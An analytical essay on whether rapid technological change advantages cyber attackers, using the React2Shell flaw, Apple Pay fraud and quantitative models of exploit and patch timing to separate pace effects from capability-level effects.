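# Is the pace of technological change itself an advantage for attackers?

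## What does it mean to say that the pace of change favors attackers?

Computer security is a contest between people who try to use computer systems without permission and people who try to stop them. Attackers use new technology to find ways in, and defenders use it to build sturdier systems and notice intruders. A common view in the field is that fast change gives attackers an advantage. *How Changing Technology Affects Security* (Schneier, 2012) gives the usual reason, which is that an attacker can start using a new tool at once, while the rest of society must first agree to adopt it.

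Scholars discuss such questions in terms of the offense-defense balance, an idea the political scientist Robert Jervis put forward in 1978 to explain when states are likely to fight. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) lists several meanings the phrase has since acquired in computer security, including the incentive to attack, the damage attacks do and the inconvenience of staying safe. The easiest meaning to work with is how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with how much defenders must spend to stop them. Whether fast change shifts that balance depends on what "fast" refers to, and people use the word for at least three different things. The life of a single software flaw illustrates them.

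### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the designers did not intend. An exploit is code or a procedure that makes use of it. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) described a vulnerability's life as a series of states: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death. In the scripting state, someone packages the attack so that people with little skill can run it. A vulnerability reaches the death state when the number of systems still vulnerable is too small to matter.

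A flaw in React, a toolkit that many websites use, went through most of these states in under two weeks in late 2025. It let an attacker run commands on a server, without logging in, by sending one specially built web request. The flaw entered React with version 19.0, the earliest release the maintainers list as affected, and went unreported until a researcher, Lachlan Davidson, told Meta about it on November 29. According to React (2025), Meta's researchers confirmed the problem on November 30, a fix existed on December 1, and the team published the fix and announced the flaw together on December 3.

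Attackers were scanning for the flaw and attempting to exploit it within hours of the announcement, according to Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. Davidson's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) puts the first real public exploit at about 30 hours after the announcement. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) reports that on December 5 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a public list of flaws that attackers are using. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) describes a server in Japan on which someone installed cryptocurrency-mining software that same day. By the evening of December 7, several groups had broken into it. Its owner found out only because a visitor noticed that the home page now carried a warning, in four languages, to install the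 fix.

Meanwhile, researchers probing the fix found two more, less serious flaws, and on December 11 React (2025) told defenders who had updated the week before to update again. A day later, ThaiCERT's *React2Shell vulnerability crisis escalates* (2025) reported that more than 50 organizations had been compromised and that CISA had moved up its deadline for installing the fix.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix is available. An n-day is one that the public already knows about, usually with a fix that many users have not installed. NIST's *Zero-Day Attack*, the US government's glossary entry, defines the term by whether the flaw was previously unknown, while *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated software repair, defines it by whether a patch has been released. A flaw that is publicly known but unpatched is therefore a zero-day only under the second definition. The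 React flaw, which came to be known as React2Shell, was an n-day under both, since the reported attacks came after both the disclosure and the fix.

Time-to-exploit is the number of days from a vulnerability's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. Patch latency is the time from a fix becoming available to its installation on the affected systems. The exposure window is the period when a working exploit exists and a system is unpatched. Schneier popularized a similar phrase in an essay excerpted in Linux Today's *Closing the Window of Exposure*. His window ends when the patch is installed, since a released patch doesn't protect a system until then.

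If patch latency and time-to-exploit are both measured from the day of the fix, the exposure window is roughly the patch latency minus the time-to-exploit. A site that installed the React fix on December 10 had a patch latency of seven days. The time-to-exploit was about zero, so the site's window was about seven days. If attackers had begun ten days before the fix, the time-to-exploit would have been −10 days and the window 17 days. If they had needed a month, the site would have had no window, even with the same patch latency.

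Vulnerabilities seldom follow this sequence exactly. Arbaugh and his colleagues found that only birth, discovery and disclosure have a necessary order, and that correction, publicity and scripting can follow in any sequence. Cyentia's *Kenna Prioritization to Prediction v6* found that only 16 percent of 473 exploited vulnerabilities followed the most common order of events. A fix can itself start the race between attackers and defenders, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was; ACM Queue likens the pair to a blueprint for an exploit. Attacks can also build slowly and continue long after a fix is available. Arbaugh and his colleagues traced a flaw in a web server program called phf that became public, with a correction, in February 1996. Someone scripted the attack in June, and intrusions climbed in August and continued until November 1998.

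### Three claims in one

Attackers clearly benefited from React2Shell. "Technology moves fast, so attackers win" could summarize what happened, but it could refer to any of three explanations.

The capability level is what the available tools can do at a given moment, whoever holds them. To claim that the level favors attackers is to claim that the tools themselves are more useful for attack than for defense. For example, programs that scan the whole internet, or that compare a patched file with its predecessor, might help an intruder more than an administrator. The side the level favors can change as the level rises. Lohn thinks that if AI makes undiscovered vulnerabilities plentiful, attackers will probably benefit more, but still more capable AI could shift the advantage back to defenders by writing provably secure software.

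Relative speed is how fast attackers act compared with defenders at a given capability level. An intruder can try an exploit within hours of its appearance, while a company may need weeks to test a fix, schedule a server restart and get approval. This gap doesn't depend on new technology, since a firm that takes thirty days to install any patch would take just as long in a year with no new inventions. Lohn points out that attackers are already quick, so defenders may gain more from tools that speed everybody up.

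The pace of change is how quickly the capability level or the systems being defended change. Saying that this pace favors attackers means that they gain from continual change, because each new tool or product opens a period in which defenders have not adjusted, and the next one arrives before they finish. The length of that period depends on the adaptation lag, the time a side needs to start using a new technology or adjust to it. Lohn argues that rapid progress favors attackers where bureaucracy is what holds defenders back.

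### The freeze test

One way to separate these claims is to imagine that a new technology arrives and then nobody releases better tools, new devices or new features. People go on attacking, repairing flaws, training staff and rewriting procedures for as long as they like. If the attackers' advantage fades as defenders catch up, it came from the pace of change, but if it persists, it came from the level of technology.

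Defenders are slower than attackers partly because they are unfamiliar with new technology, and that slowness would wear off in the frozen world like any other adaptation lag. The rest comes from routines such as the thirty-day patching cycle, which would keep putting defenders at a disadvantage for as long as people kept finding flaws in the frozen software. That could be a long time. Lohn notes that the rate at which people discover vulnerabilities is consistent with an endless supply, though he doubts that the supply is truly infinite. By this test, routine slowness therefore counts as a level effect, because it comes from how the two sides work with the tools they have, and a pause in technology would not remove it.

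Economists have formalized a similar test. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models the risk of human extinction, but the same structure applies to computer security. In one version of the model, the danger per unit of time is a function δ(A) of the technology level A. If A is frozen, the danger stays at δ(A) forever, and because δ(A) is above zero, disaster is eventually certain. In another version, the danger rises with the speed at which A grows, so a freeze removes it. Writers on the subject call these state risk and transition (or step) risk, a distinction that EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces to Nick Bostrom. In computer security, a pace effect would fade after a freeze rather than disappear at once, because defenders would still need time to adjust to technologies that had already arrived. This adjustment time is called the transition period.

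### Paying by phone

Apple Pay, which lets people pay in shops by holding a phone to the till, launched in October 2014. At the time, criminals sold two kinds of stolen card data, as Krebs on Security (2015) explained. Data copied from a card's magnetic stripe sold for $10 to $30, because a thief could write it onto blank plastic and use the card in shops. Numbers and security codes taken from online stores sold for $1 to $5, because they worked only online. Apple Pay removed that limit, because a thief could type the cheaper data into a phone and use it to buy goods such as televisions in shops.

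Banks made it easier than necessary for thieves to add stolen cards to Apple Pay. Most participating banks did little to check that the person adding a card actually had it, and their call centers relied on personal details that thieves could buy. *Apple Pay's pitch* (Tsukayama and Halzack, 2015) reports one payments analyst's upper estimate that 6 percent of Apple Pay purchases used stolen cards, 60 times the rate for swiped cards. The banks evidently saw a problem, because within months they were adding steps to the sign-up, such as a one-time code sent to the customer's registered phone or email address (AppleInsider, *Banks reportedly clamp down on Apple Pay card provisioning*). The advantage thieves drew from those hasty early checks is a pace effect, because it would have disappeared as banks fixed the checks even if technology had stopped changing.

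Another weakness survived. A decade later, thieves get the one-time code by tricking the victim into giving it to them. Krebs on Security (2025) describes how a fake message leads the victim to a website that collects the card details. The thieves then start adding the card to their own phone, the bank texts a code to the victim, and the victim types it into the fake site. The thieves load several stolen wallets onto each phone and sell the phones in bulk. In December 2025, Krebs on Security was still reporting thousands of new web addresses for this scam within a few days. The weakness seems to be part of the design, because a card can be added to a phone wallet remotely using only information, and people can be tricked into revealing that information.

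That looks like a level effect, and it probably mostly is. But for *How fraudsters could steal your card without it ever leaving your wallet*, Which? asked British banks how they approve new wallets. Chase and Monzo have never used one-time codes for this, TSB is moving to approval inside its own app, and Starling dropped the codes for Google's wallet in 2022 while keeping them as one option for Apple's. If the banks without codes suffer much less of this fraud, then a good part of what looks permanent is only a very long lag in adapting. Technology has also kept changing since 2015. The thieves now send their messages through Apple's and Google's internet messaging services, which bypass the phone networks.

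### Why the answer matters, and what could supply it

A pace effect and a level effect call for opposite policies. Extra time helps defenders against a pace effect. Developers can show them a new tool before releasing it widely, regulators can slow a rollout, and organizations can shorten the lag by training staff and simplifying approvals. Delay only postpones the danger from a level effect, and the remedy is different technology, such as programming languages that rule out whole classes of flaw or a wallet that can't be opened with a code read out to a stranger. Delay may even do harm. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if danger depends on the level of technology and a safer level lies ahead, moving faster lowers the total risk because people spend less time at the dangerous levels. Routine slowness calls for measures such as automatic updates and patches that do not need a restart.

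Most published figures mix level, relative speed and pace. The average time-to-exploit could fall because tools for writing exploits got better, because attackers became better organized, or because new software kept giving them fresh and easy flaws. The dates are also unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected open records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. For about two-thirds, the earliest exploitation date was the day a catalog listed the flaw, and only 15.7 percent had any dated evidence of a patch. React2Shell's time-to-exploit, for example, is zero days by Cloudflare's observations and two by the KEV listing. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also warn that averaging zero-days and n-days together gives a figure that describes neither.

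Better evidence would come from cases where one of these things varies while some of the others stay constant. Records that follow one technology from its launch until long after it stops being new, as with phone payments, can show whether an advantage fades. Comparing software that changes often with software that changes rarely, in the same years and against the same attackers, isolates the effect of how fast the defended systems change. Comparing organizations that adjust to one new technology at different speeds, like the British banks, measures how much harm the lag causes. Trials that give attackers and defenders the same tool and enough time to master it come closest to the freeze, although they leave out the procurement, testing and downtime that slow real defenders.

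## Why might attackers gain more than defenders from fast change?

The best-known argument comes from a story that Schneier, a security technologist, told in 2012. At the end of the horse-and-buggy era, a bank robber who had a motorcar could immediately use it to escape. The town's police department first had to decide that it needed a car, find the money, choose and buy a model, train its officers and write policies. Schneier adds that one quick department would not have been enough, because the robber could move to another town. A police car protects the town that buys it but pushes the robber onto the neighbors, so the region is safer only when most towns have one.

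This argument depends on pace, because if technology had stopped with the motorcar, every police department would eventually have bought one and robbers would have lost their head start.

Schneier saw the same pattern in online crime. Within a decade or so of the internet's commercialization, criminals had set up websites such as CardersMarket and DarkMarket to trade stolen card data. Police spent most of a decade catching up, partly because cities couldn't replace their old-school detectives with people who understood the internet. The Mafia was also slow to move online, but new criminals moved quickly. Newcomers can join at any time, so attackers as a group adapt fast even if established criminals don't, whereas a city can't replace its police force in the same way.

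Defenders, unlike attackers, face a similar problem with AI tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is no standard way to check the quality of these tools, which makes it hard for defenders to adopt them in critical sectors where reliability is essential.

Schneier also lists exceptions. Fingerprinting helped police identify suspects and gave criminals nothing, and the same goes for car immobilizers, house alarms and computer authentication. Radio helped both sides, but it helped police more. These are level effects because they depend on what the technology does. They limit the argument from pace, since attackers get no head start from an invention they have no use for, however suddenly it arrives. AI may have begun as an exception too. According to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, it has traditionally helped defenders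 do more and respond in real time.

A new technology that favors defenders can lose some of its advantage once attackers find a way around it. Schneier on Security's *Security Risks of Biometrics* describes a gang in Malaysia that cut off a car owner's finger to get past the fingerprint reader on his Mercedes.

### How quick are attackers?

Many attackers are not early adopters, although the getaway-car argument assumes they are. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) reviews measurements of attacks on ordinary computers and finds that a handful of vulnerabilities account for the vast majority of attacks. Exploit kits, packaged attack tools that criminals sell to each other, had settled at three or four exploits each. Attackers used the same exploits for about 600 days before replacing them at scale.

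The 600-day figure describes most attacks, so it is consistent with attackers trying React2Shell within hours, since those were only the first few attacks. Attackers can move fast when it benefits them, but usually it doesn't, because their old exploits still work against companies that are slow to patch, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls "trailing-edge organizations".

Criminals don't invent much either. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of how cybercriminals use AI, notes that new classes of vulnerability rarely if ever come from the criminal underground, which lacks the money, skills and equipment for research. They come mostly from academics, security companies and government agencies. This is good evidence against the view that criminals are ahead technically, but Schneier's argument doesn't depend on that view, since the robber in his example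 didn't invent the car.

The narrower claim that remains is that attackers gain from a new technology if a few of them adopt it early and it works better than what they already have. React2Shell met both conditions.

### The security gap

Schneier calls the delay between attackers' use of a technology and society's response a "security gap". In *The Battle for Power on the Internet*, on his blog Schneier on Security, he says this gap is greater when there is more technology and when technology changes rapidly, because society can't keep up with the people exploiting all of the innovations at once.

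That reason supports a slightly different conclusion from the one he draws. If police need ten years to adjust to a new kind of crime, they need ten years whether the next kind arrives in two years or in twenty. Faster change makes more of these delays overlap, and if they compete for the same staff and money, each may then take longer. Quartz's *How to understand “The battle for power on the internet”*, a reply to the essay, objects that technology has always opened such a gap between the nimble and the slow. That is a fair objection to the idea that the gap is new, but not to the idea that it grows with the pace of change.

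The same essay gives the best reason to expect the gap to close. Criminals and dissidents can use a new technology sooner, but large institutions use it more effectively once they work out how, because they have more power for it to magnify. Syrian dissidents used Facebook to organize, and then the Syrian government used it to find out whom to arrest. In *The Quick vs. the Strong* (Schneier on Security, 2017), Schneier thought that the trends favored the strong but that later technologies could tip the balance back. On this view, a technology that starts out helping attackers can end up helping defenders more.

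In *Our Security Models Will Never Work*, Schneier (2013) makes another argument that sounds similar but concerns the level of technology, not its pace. He points out that weapons and malware become more destructive as technology advances, so a single attacker can do more damage. Society can tolerate some thieves with baseball bats but far fewer people with home-made viruses. Stopping progress would keep this danger from growing, but it wouldn't remove the danger already there.

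### One flaw is enough

Schneier also argued in 2012 that defenders must guard against every possible attack, while an attacker needs to find only one flaw. New technology makes systems more complicated, which creates more possible attacks, and attackers can try each one before society responds. Airports, for example, brought in shoe scanners after a man tried to blow up a plane with his shoes.

Defenders would still have to protect every part of a complicated system if technology stopped changing. Attackers' advantage from moving first does depend partly on the pace of change, because each new system opens up attacks that no one has tried before.

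Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) illustrates the attacker's advantage with a hypothetical example. In it, a product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which shows up on average once in a billion hours of testing, so testers find one bug per thousand hours. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a thousand hours a year to spare, so he finds one bug. Brian, whose job is to stop him, benefits from ten million hours of testing a year. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 bugs and so has a 10 percent chance of having found Paddy's. But his figures give 10,000 bugs and a 1 percent chance, which makes the defender's position worse than he calculated.

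If nobody changed the product and Brian, the defender, fixed every bug he found, he would remove about 1 percent of the remaining bugs each year and need about 70 years to get through half of them. The advantage held by Paddy, the attacker, therefore comes almost entirely from the bugs already in the product, not from the pace of change. Change makes it worse in one respect, because a new version with new bugs every few years would keep Brian near the start.

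Anderson's result depends on different testers finding different bugs. Lohn's 2025 review of the arguments about which side has the advantage gives an AI version of the same contest. A defending system that closes a million likely ways in can still lose to a weaker attacker that knows only a thousand, if even one of the thousand is missing from the million. But if the better system finds everything the worse one finds, and more, the attacker cannot get in without equal ability. Which case is closer to the truth is an important empirical question.

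Even when attackers find a flaw, one is often not enough. Lohn notes that an intruder may have to get past a firewall, install software without triggering the antivirus, and then move data without looking suspicious, and a mistake at any stage can end the attack. There are exceptions, such as Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed private information on many websites in 2014 with few other defenses in the way. Lohn has also warned that adaptive attackers using AI at large scale may break down this layered defense, according to CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025).

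Anderson considered some ways Brian's disadvantage might shrink. If only one bug in a hundred matters for security, Paddy needs about a hundred helpers, which is still far less effort than Brian's. A single change might remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) rules out a common kind of memory error. Or the maker could keep the security-critical part of the product small enough for testers to find all its bugs. Anderson doubted, for economic reasons, that makers would do this soon.

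### Ship first, secure later

Some products become more valuable as more people use them. Software is also expensive to write and almost free to copy, and customers find it costly to switch. Anderson argues that markets like this tend to end up with one dominant firm, so being early matters a great deal. A company that spends an extra year on security may lose its customers to a rival. He describes the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and considers it perfectly rational.

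Security also gets in the way of the outside developers a new platform needs to attract. Windows 95 and 98 had little security. Windows NT had proper access controls, but they often made no difference because most applications ran with administrator privileges.

The race to be first depends on the pace of change, because it lasts only while there is a new market to win. If new markets open more often, more of the software in use will be early, carelessly written versions. Companies' wish to please developers lasts longer, because a company that already dominates its market still needs people to write programs for its platform.

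Schneier's police department takes three years to buy a car it would like to have sooner, but Anderson's software company chooses to leave security for version 3. Better training or simpler procurement would not change that choice, but making the company pay for the losses might. Anderson's example is cash machine fraud. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. American banks suffered much less fraud and spent less on security.

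The usual defense of releasing software early is that it is easy to repair. Vice's *Patching is failing as a security paradigm* contrasts software companies, which try to update quickly when someone finds a problem, with makers of buildings, aircraft and medicines, which do a great deal of checking in advance that makes every change slow and expensive. A fast-moving industry that is good at updating could in principle be safer than a slow one that isn't, but only if customers install the updates. When they don't, the customers bear most of the losses, not the software company.

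### What defenders have on their side

Lohn's review collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, without trying to decide between them. The counts don't settle the question either, but few of the arguments concern speed. On the attackers' side, only two are mainly about slow defenders. The first is that defenders have to keep their systems running. Failures like the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that grounded airlines in 2024 lead people to test patches before installing them. The second is bureaucracy, for which Lohn cites Schneier's 2012 essay, so the review and the essay are not independent evidence. The other seven, such as the attacker's freedom to choose a target, would apply equally if technology stopped changing.

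Perhaps the defenders' most important advantage is that they design the environment they defend. They decide which computers connect to which, what each user may do and whether to use a risky product at all. This is a level effect, but it depends on having time. Lohn notes that defenders can set up their protections before a system goes live, but that business deadlines may push them to hurry. Fast change can therefore weaken this advantage.

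Defenders can also watch their own networks openly, while an intruder has to hide. Change can hurt defenders here too, because they need to know what is on the network. Rob Joyce, when he ran the US National Security Agency's hacking team, said that his people put in the time to know a target's network better than its designers did, including which technologies were actually in use, which were not always the ones the owners intended.

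Relative speed also matters, and defenders can partly control it. Many systems already lock a user out after several wrong passwords. Lohn suggests that they could likewise delay large file transfers, or the mass encryption that ransomware relies on, until a person approves. Such delays reduce productivity somewhat, so they make sense mainly for rare and dangerous actions.

Attackers often go slowly on purpose, because moving too much data or scanning too many machines at once sets off alarms, and because a serious intrusion has several stages that depend on each other. Some analysts think Russia's cyberattacks did less than expected in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine because the hackers had too little time to prepare. Lohn points out that an ordinary update, installed for reasons unrelated to security, can disable an attack that took months to build. Rapid change therefore helps an opportunist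 looking for any vulnerable system more than it helps a spy who has spent months studying a particular one.

Some experimental evidence suggests that attackers have no large built-in advantage when both sides have similar tools. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in live contests in which they had to break into opponents' machines while protecting their own. When a defense counted only if the service stayed available, the agents' success at defending and at breaking in did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This does not prove that the two were equal. The contests also tested the level of technology, not how fast it changes, and had none of the staged rollouts and conflicting software that slow down real organizations.

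### What the arguments predict

If the pace of change itself helps attackers, their advantage should appear early, soon after a technology becomes common and before defenders have worked out procedures for it. It should then fade, and may reverse, as large institutions learn to use the technology well. Anthropic has forecast roughly this pattern for AI. The advantage should be small or absent for inventions that attackers can't use, such as fingerprinting.

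Attackers' advantage should also be largest where many separate parties must act to adjust. They should benefit for longer from a flaw that thousands of hospitals or police forces must each deal with than from one that a single company can fix on everyone's devices overnight. If Anderson is right about markets, security should be weakest in young products whose makers are still competing for customers.

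Finally, the advantage should shrink if technology stops changing. In this respect the pace argument differs from the thirty-day patching cycle and from the contest between Paddy and Brian, which would look much the same decades into a freeze. But technology rarely stops changing, and where the gaps overlap, the attackers' advantage can look permanent even though each gap is temporary.

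## If both sides speed up equally, does anything change?

The argument that attackers have the advantage has so far depended on one side being faster than the other. If a new tool instead made both sides ten times faster on the same day, it seems nothing should change, because intruders would break in ten times sooner and defenders would notice them ten times sooner.

Several researchers have built mathematical models of this contest. The models are too simple to predict how often a real company will be broken into. They are useful because building one requires stating what speeds up and what doesn't, and the answer depends mostly on that.

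### Slowing the intruder down

*Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) starts from the idea that a defense only has to delay intruders long enough for someone to notice them. In its simplest model, an attacker breaks defenses at a steady rate while defenders find and repair the broken ones. The number of broken defenses rises, then levels off at the time defenders need to find and repair a break divided by the time the attacker needs to find and break a defense. If defenders take ten days and the attacker takes one, about ten defenses are down at any moment, so eleven are enough. With enough defenses, defenders can therefore be much slower than the attacker and still be safe. Since only the ratio of the two times matters, making both sides ten times faster would still leave about ten defenses down.

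That version assumes that a broken defense stays visibly broken. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) considers a harder case, in which intruders cover their tracks and can be caught only while they are working on a defense. If an attacker needs time τ to beat one defense, and defenders detect an active attacker at rate λ, the chance of beating one defense undetected is e^(−λτ), and the chance of beating n of them undetected is e^(−λτn). The product λτ measures the attacker's and defenders' relative speed. When it equals 1, defenders take as long on average to notice an intruder as the intruder takes to beat one defense.

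If both sides become s times faster, λ rises by a factor of s, τ falls by the same factor, and the product stays the same. A single attempt is exactly as likely to succeed as before. But each attempt now takes less time, so attackers can make more of them in a year. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

L = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))^N

With λτ = 1 and ten defenses, about one attempt in 22,000 succeeds. A hundred attempts in a year give a 0.45 percent chance of a breach. If everything runs ten times faster, attackers have time for a thousand attempts a year, and the chance rises to 4.4 percent.

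So an equal speed-up does change something, because the defender's odds stay the same per attempt but become almost ten times worse per year. Odds per year seem the better measure, because a stolen customer database does as much harm as it did when computers were slower.

A twofold speed-up for attackers alone is much more dangerous than a tenfold speed-up for everyone. It lowers λτ to 0.5, and even if the number of attempts stays at 100, the chance of a breach rises from 0.45 percent to 49 percent.

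Defenders can also offset an equal speed-up with a few extra defenses. When λτ = 1, each extra defense cuts an attempt's chance of success to 37 percent of what it was, so three extra defenses more than offset a tenfold increase in attempts. Offsetting the twofold change in relative speed takes ten extra defenses.

Lohn's formula for the number of attempts that fit into a given period contains a mistake. An attacker who beats each defense with probability e^(−λτ) works on an average of 1/(1 − e^(−λτ)) defenses per attempt, counting the one where the attacker is caught, but Lohn writes 1/e^(−λτ). With λτ = 1, the corrected number of attempts is about 1.7 times his. His formula also implies that better detection reduces the number of attempts. Better detection should increase the number, because an attacker who is caught sooner can start again sooner.

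His main result still holds, since the number of attempts rises in proportion to speed under either formula. In one of his examples, a thousand attackers each have enough time to beat 100,000 single defenses, and the defender accepts a 0.1 percent chance of a breach. That defender needs 25 defenses, or 39 if both sides become a million times faster. The correction changes neither figure.

The weak point is the assumption that defenses fail independently, since one stolen administrator password may get an attacker past several of them. Lohn's 2019 paper allows for this with a factor that makes each further defense more likely to fail once the others have. If that factor is 2, an extra defense cuts the attacker's chances only to 74 percent of what they were, and defenders need eight more defenses instead of three to make up for a tenfold speed-up. Lohn also assumes a constant detection rate,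 so an intruder is as likely to be caught in the first minute as in the last.

In another version, attackers learn, so a defense they have broken stays broken for them until defenders catch them and repair everything. Lohn considers 100,000 attackers facing 15 defenses, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break, with a 5 percent chance of detection at every attempt. The chance that at least one attacker gets through is a little under 5 percent. Lohn counts attempts rather than time, so speed doesn't appear in the formula, but it matters if attackers use the time they save to come back. If each returns ten times, the chance rises to about 36 percent, and adding three more defenses lowers it to about 2 percent. This version leaves out attackers who tell each other what they have learned.

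### Writing a patch and installing it

When a flaw gives direct access to a machine, layers of defense matter less, and the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders act first. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models this race with three curves fitted to earlier measurements.

The first curve is the share of flaws for which someone has written a patch, counting only the 22 percent of flaws that became public before a patch was ready. Developers write many of these patches quickly and a few very late, and they finish about 63 percent within 18 days. The second curve is the share of systems whose owners have installed an available patch, which reaches half after about 100 days. The third is the share of flaws for which someone has written an exploit. It rises fast and then flattens, reaching about half after 50 days and just under 80 percent after a year.

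A system is exploitable if it is unpatched and an exploit exists, so the model multiplies the share of systems that are unpatched by the share of flaws that have exploits. The result peaks at 41 percent on day 55, when about 78 percent of systems are unpatched and about 52 percent of flaws have exploits. After that, patching lowers the exploitable share faster than new exploits raise it, and after a year 8.5 percent of systems are still exploitable.

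The curves also show that the delay in installing patches matters most. By day 100, about 37 percent of systems are exploitable. If developers could write every patch instantly, the figure would still be about 31 percent, because writing the patch is already the quick part. If owners installed patches five times faster, it would be about 10 percent.

Technology speeds up coding more easily than the testing and scheduling that delay patch installation. In a companion brief, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), Lohn and Jackson consider what happens if both exploits and patches appear instantly. On day 100, 30 percent more systems are exposed than in the baseline, because installing patches takes as long as before. Instant coding removes the attackers' main delay but only a small part of the defenders'.

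If all three curves ran ten times faster, they would keep their shape. The peak would still be 41 percent, but it would come after five or six days, and exposure would fall to 8.5 percent in a little over five weeks. Each flaw would do less harm than it does now.

Lohn and Jackson assume that the stages are independent, although a flaw that is easy to exploit may also be easy to patch. They also assume that attackers can use an exploit everywhere as soon as it exists, so the 41 percent is the share of systems that attackers could break into, whether or not they do.

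### Delays that cannot shrink

Suppose, as a made-up example, that attackers take 40 days to produce a working exploit after a flaw becomes public, and defenders take 60 days to write, test and install the patch. Each flaw then leaves systems exposed for 20 days. If everything becomes ten times faster, including the rate at which flaws turn up, the exploit takes 4 days and the patch takes 6, so each flaw leaves systems exposed for 2 days. But ten flaws now turn up in the time that one used to, so the total exposure is still 20 days.

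Next, suppose 30 of the defenders' 60 days can't shrink. They might be a mandatory test period, or the wait for the one night a month when a hospital can restart its servers. The other 30 days shrink to 3, so patching takes 33 days and the window is 29 days.

| | Before | All ten times faster | Ten times faster, 30 days fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to produce an exploit | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Days to write and install the patch | 60 | 6 | 33 |
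| Exposure window per flaw, in days | 20 | 2 | 29 |
| Flaws in the same period | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total days of exposure | 20 | 20 | 290 |

In general, total exposure is (P − E) + (s − 1)F, where P is the time to patch, E is the time to exploit, F is the part of P that can't shrink, and s is the speed-up. The fixed delay hardly mattered at first because it was only half of a 60-day process. After the speed-up, it accounts for nearly all of the exposure.

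Attackers have fixed delays too. Lohn mentions that a phishing message has to wait for a person to read it, and that a hard drive encrypts at the same speed whether a human or an AI gives the command. If G is the fixed part of the attackers' time, total exposure becomes (P − E) + (s − 1)(F − G). The general speed-up hurts defenders only if their fixed delays are longer than the attackers'. This is probably usual, since defenders' fixed delays include waiting for other people's approval, which attackers don't need.

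Whether the extra exposure would survive a freeze in technology depends on why flaws turn up ten times as often. If developers are writing more code, a freeze would stop the new flaws and the exposure would fall. If better tools are finding old flaws, the exposure would last until those flaws ran out, so it would come from the level of technology rather than the pace of change.

The illustration leaves out what attackers do during the days of exposure. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) includes this by treating open vulnerabilities as a queue. Each vulnerability leaves the queue when defenders patch it or attackers first exploit it, and attackers succeed more often when more flaws are open. When every rate is multiplied by four, the typical number of open flaws stays the same, just as total exposure did in the table. But successful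 exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time, because attackers exploit the same number of open flaws four times as fast.

Yun and colleagues write in their introduction that exploits can rise more than proportionally even when both sides speed up equally. But in their figures, multiplying every rate by four raises exploits exactly fourfold, as one should expect, since it is the same as running the clock four times as fast. When they speed up everything except the defense, exploits rise to 13.23, more than six times the starting figure.

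The absolute numbers are less reliable than the ratios. In the starting case, five flaws arrive per unit of time and defenders can patch 2.5, so attackers must eventually exploit about 2.5, not 2.06. The calculation also assumes that a flaw is equally likely to leave the queue at any time, however long it has been there. The paper's own data on open-source software show that some flaws last far longer than this assumption implies.

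*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more alarming result with a model in which attackers attract other attackers. The crowd of attackers around each flaw grows until defenders have found the flaw and finished the repairs queued ahead of it. The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the crowd grows more slowly than defenders find flaws and more slowly than they clear the queue. At first, the crowd grows at a rate of 0.15, defenders find flaws at a rate of 0.25, and their spare patching capacity is 0.20, so each flaw is exploited 34 times on average.

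If both sides then double their abilities, defenders find flaws at a rate of 0.50 and their spare patching capacity rises to 1.20. But the crowd grows at 0.55, faster than defenders find flaws, so the average becomes infinite. This happens because a few flaws go unnoticed for a very long time and draw enormous crowds in the model, not because every flaw attracts endless attacks.

The crowd's growth rate more than doubled because it is the arrival rate minus the departure rate. Attackers arrive at a rate of 0.40 for each one already there and leave, after using the flaw, at a rate of 0.25. Cosandal and colleagues double only the arrival rate. If attackers also left twice as fast, the same formula would give about 7 exploits per flaw, far fewer than at the start. If new flaws also appeared twice as often, it would give 34 again.

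The result is therefore another case where something didn't speed up, this time on the attackers' side. It also depends on a crowd of attackers that can grow without limit. In the paper's alternative model, where attackers lose interest in a flaw as it ages, the average always stays finite.

### When both sides have to learn something new

All these models describe two sides that already know how to use their tools. The getaway-car argument is about the period before that, when the technology has arrived but defenders haven't adjusted to it. A second made-up example covers this case.

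Suppose a new generation of technology arrives every T months, and attackers take A months to learn to exploit it and defenders take D months to learn to protect it. Each generation then gives attackers a head start of D − A months. On average, attackers have mastered (D − A)/T generations that defenders haven't.

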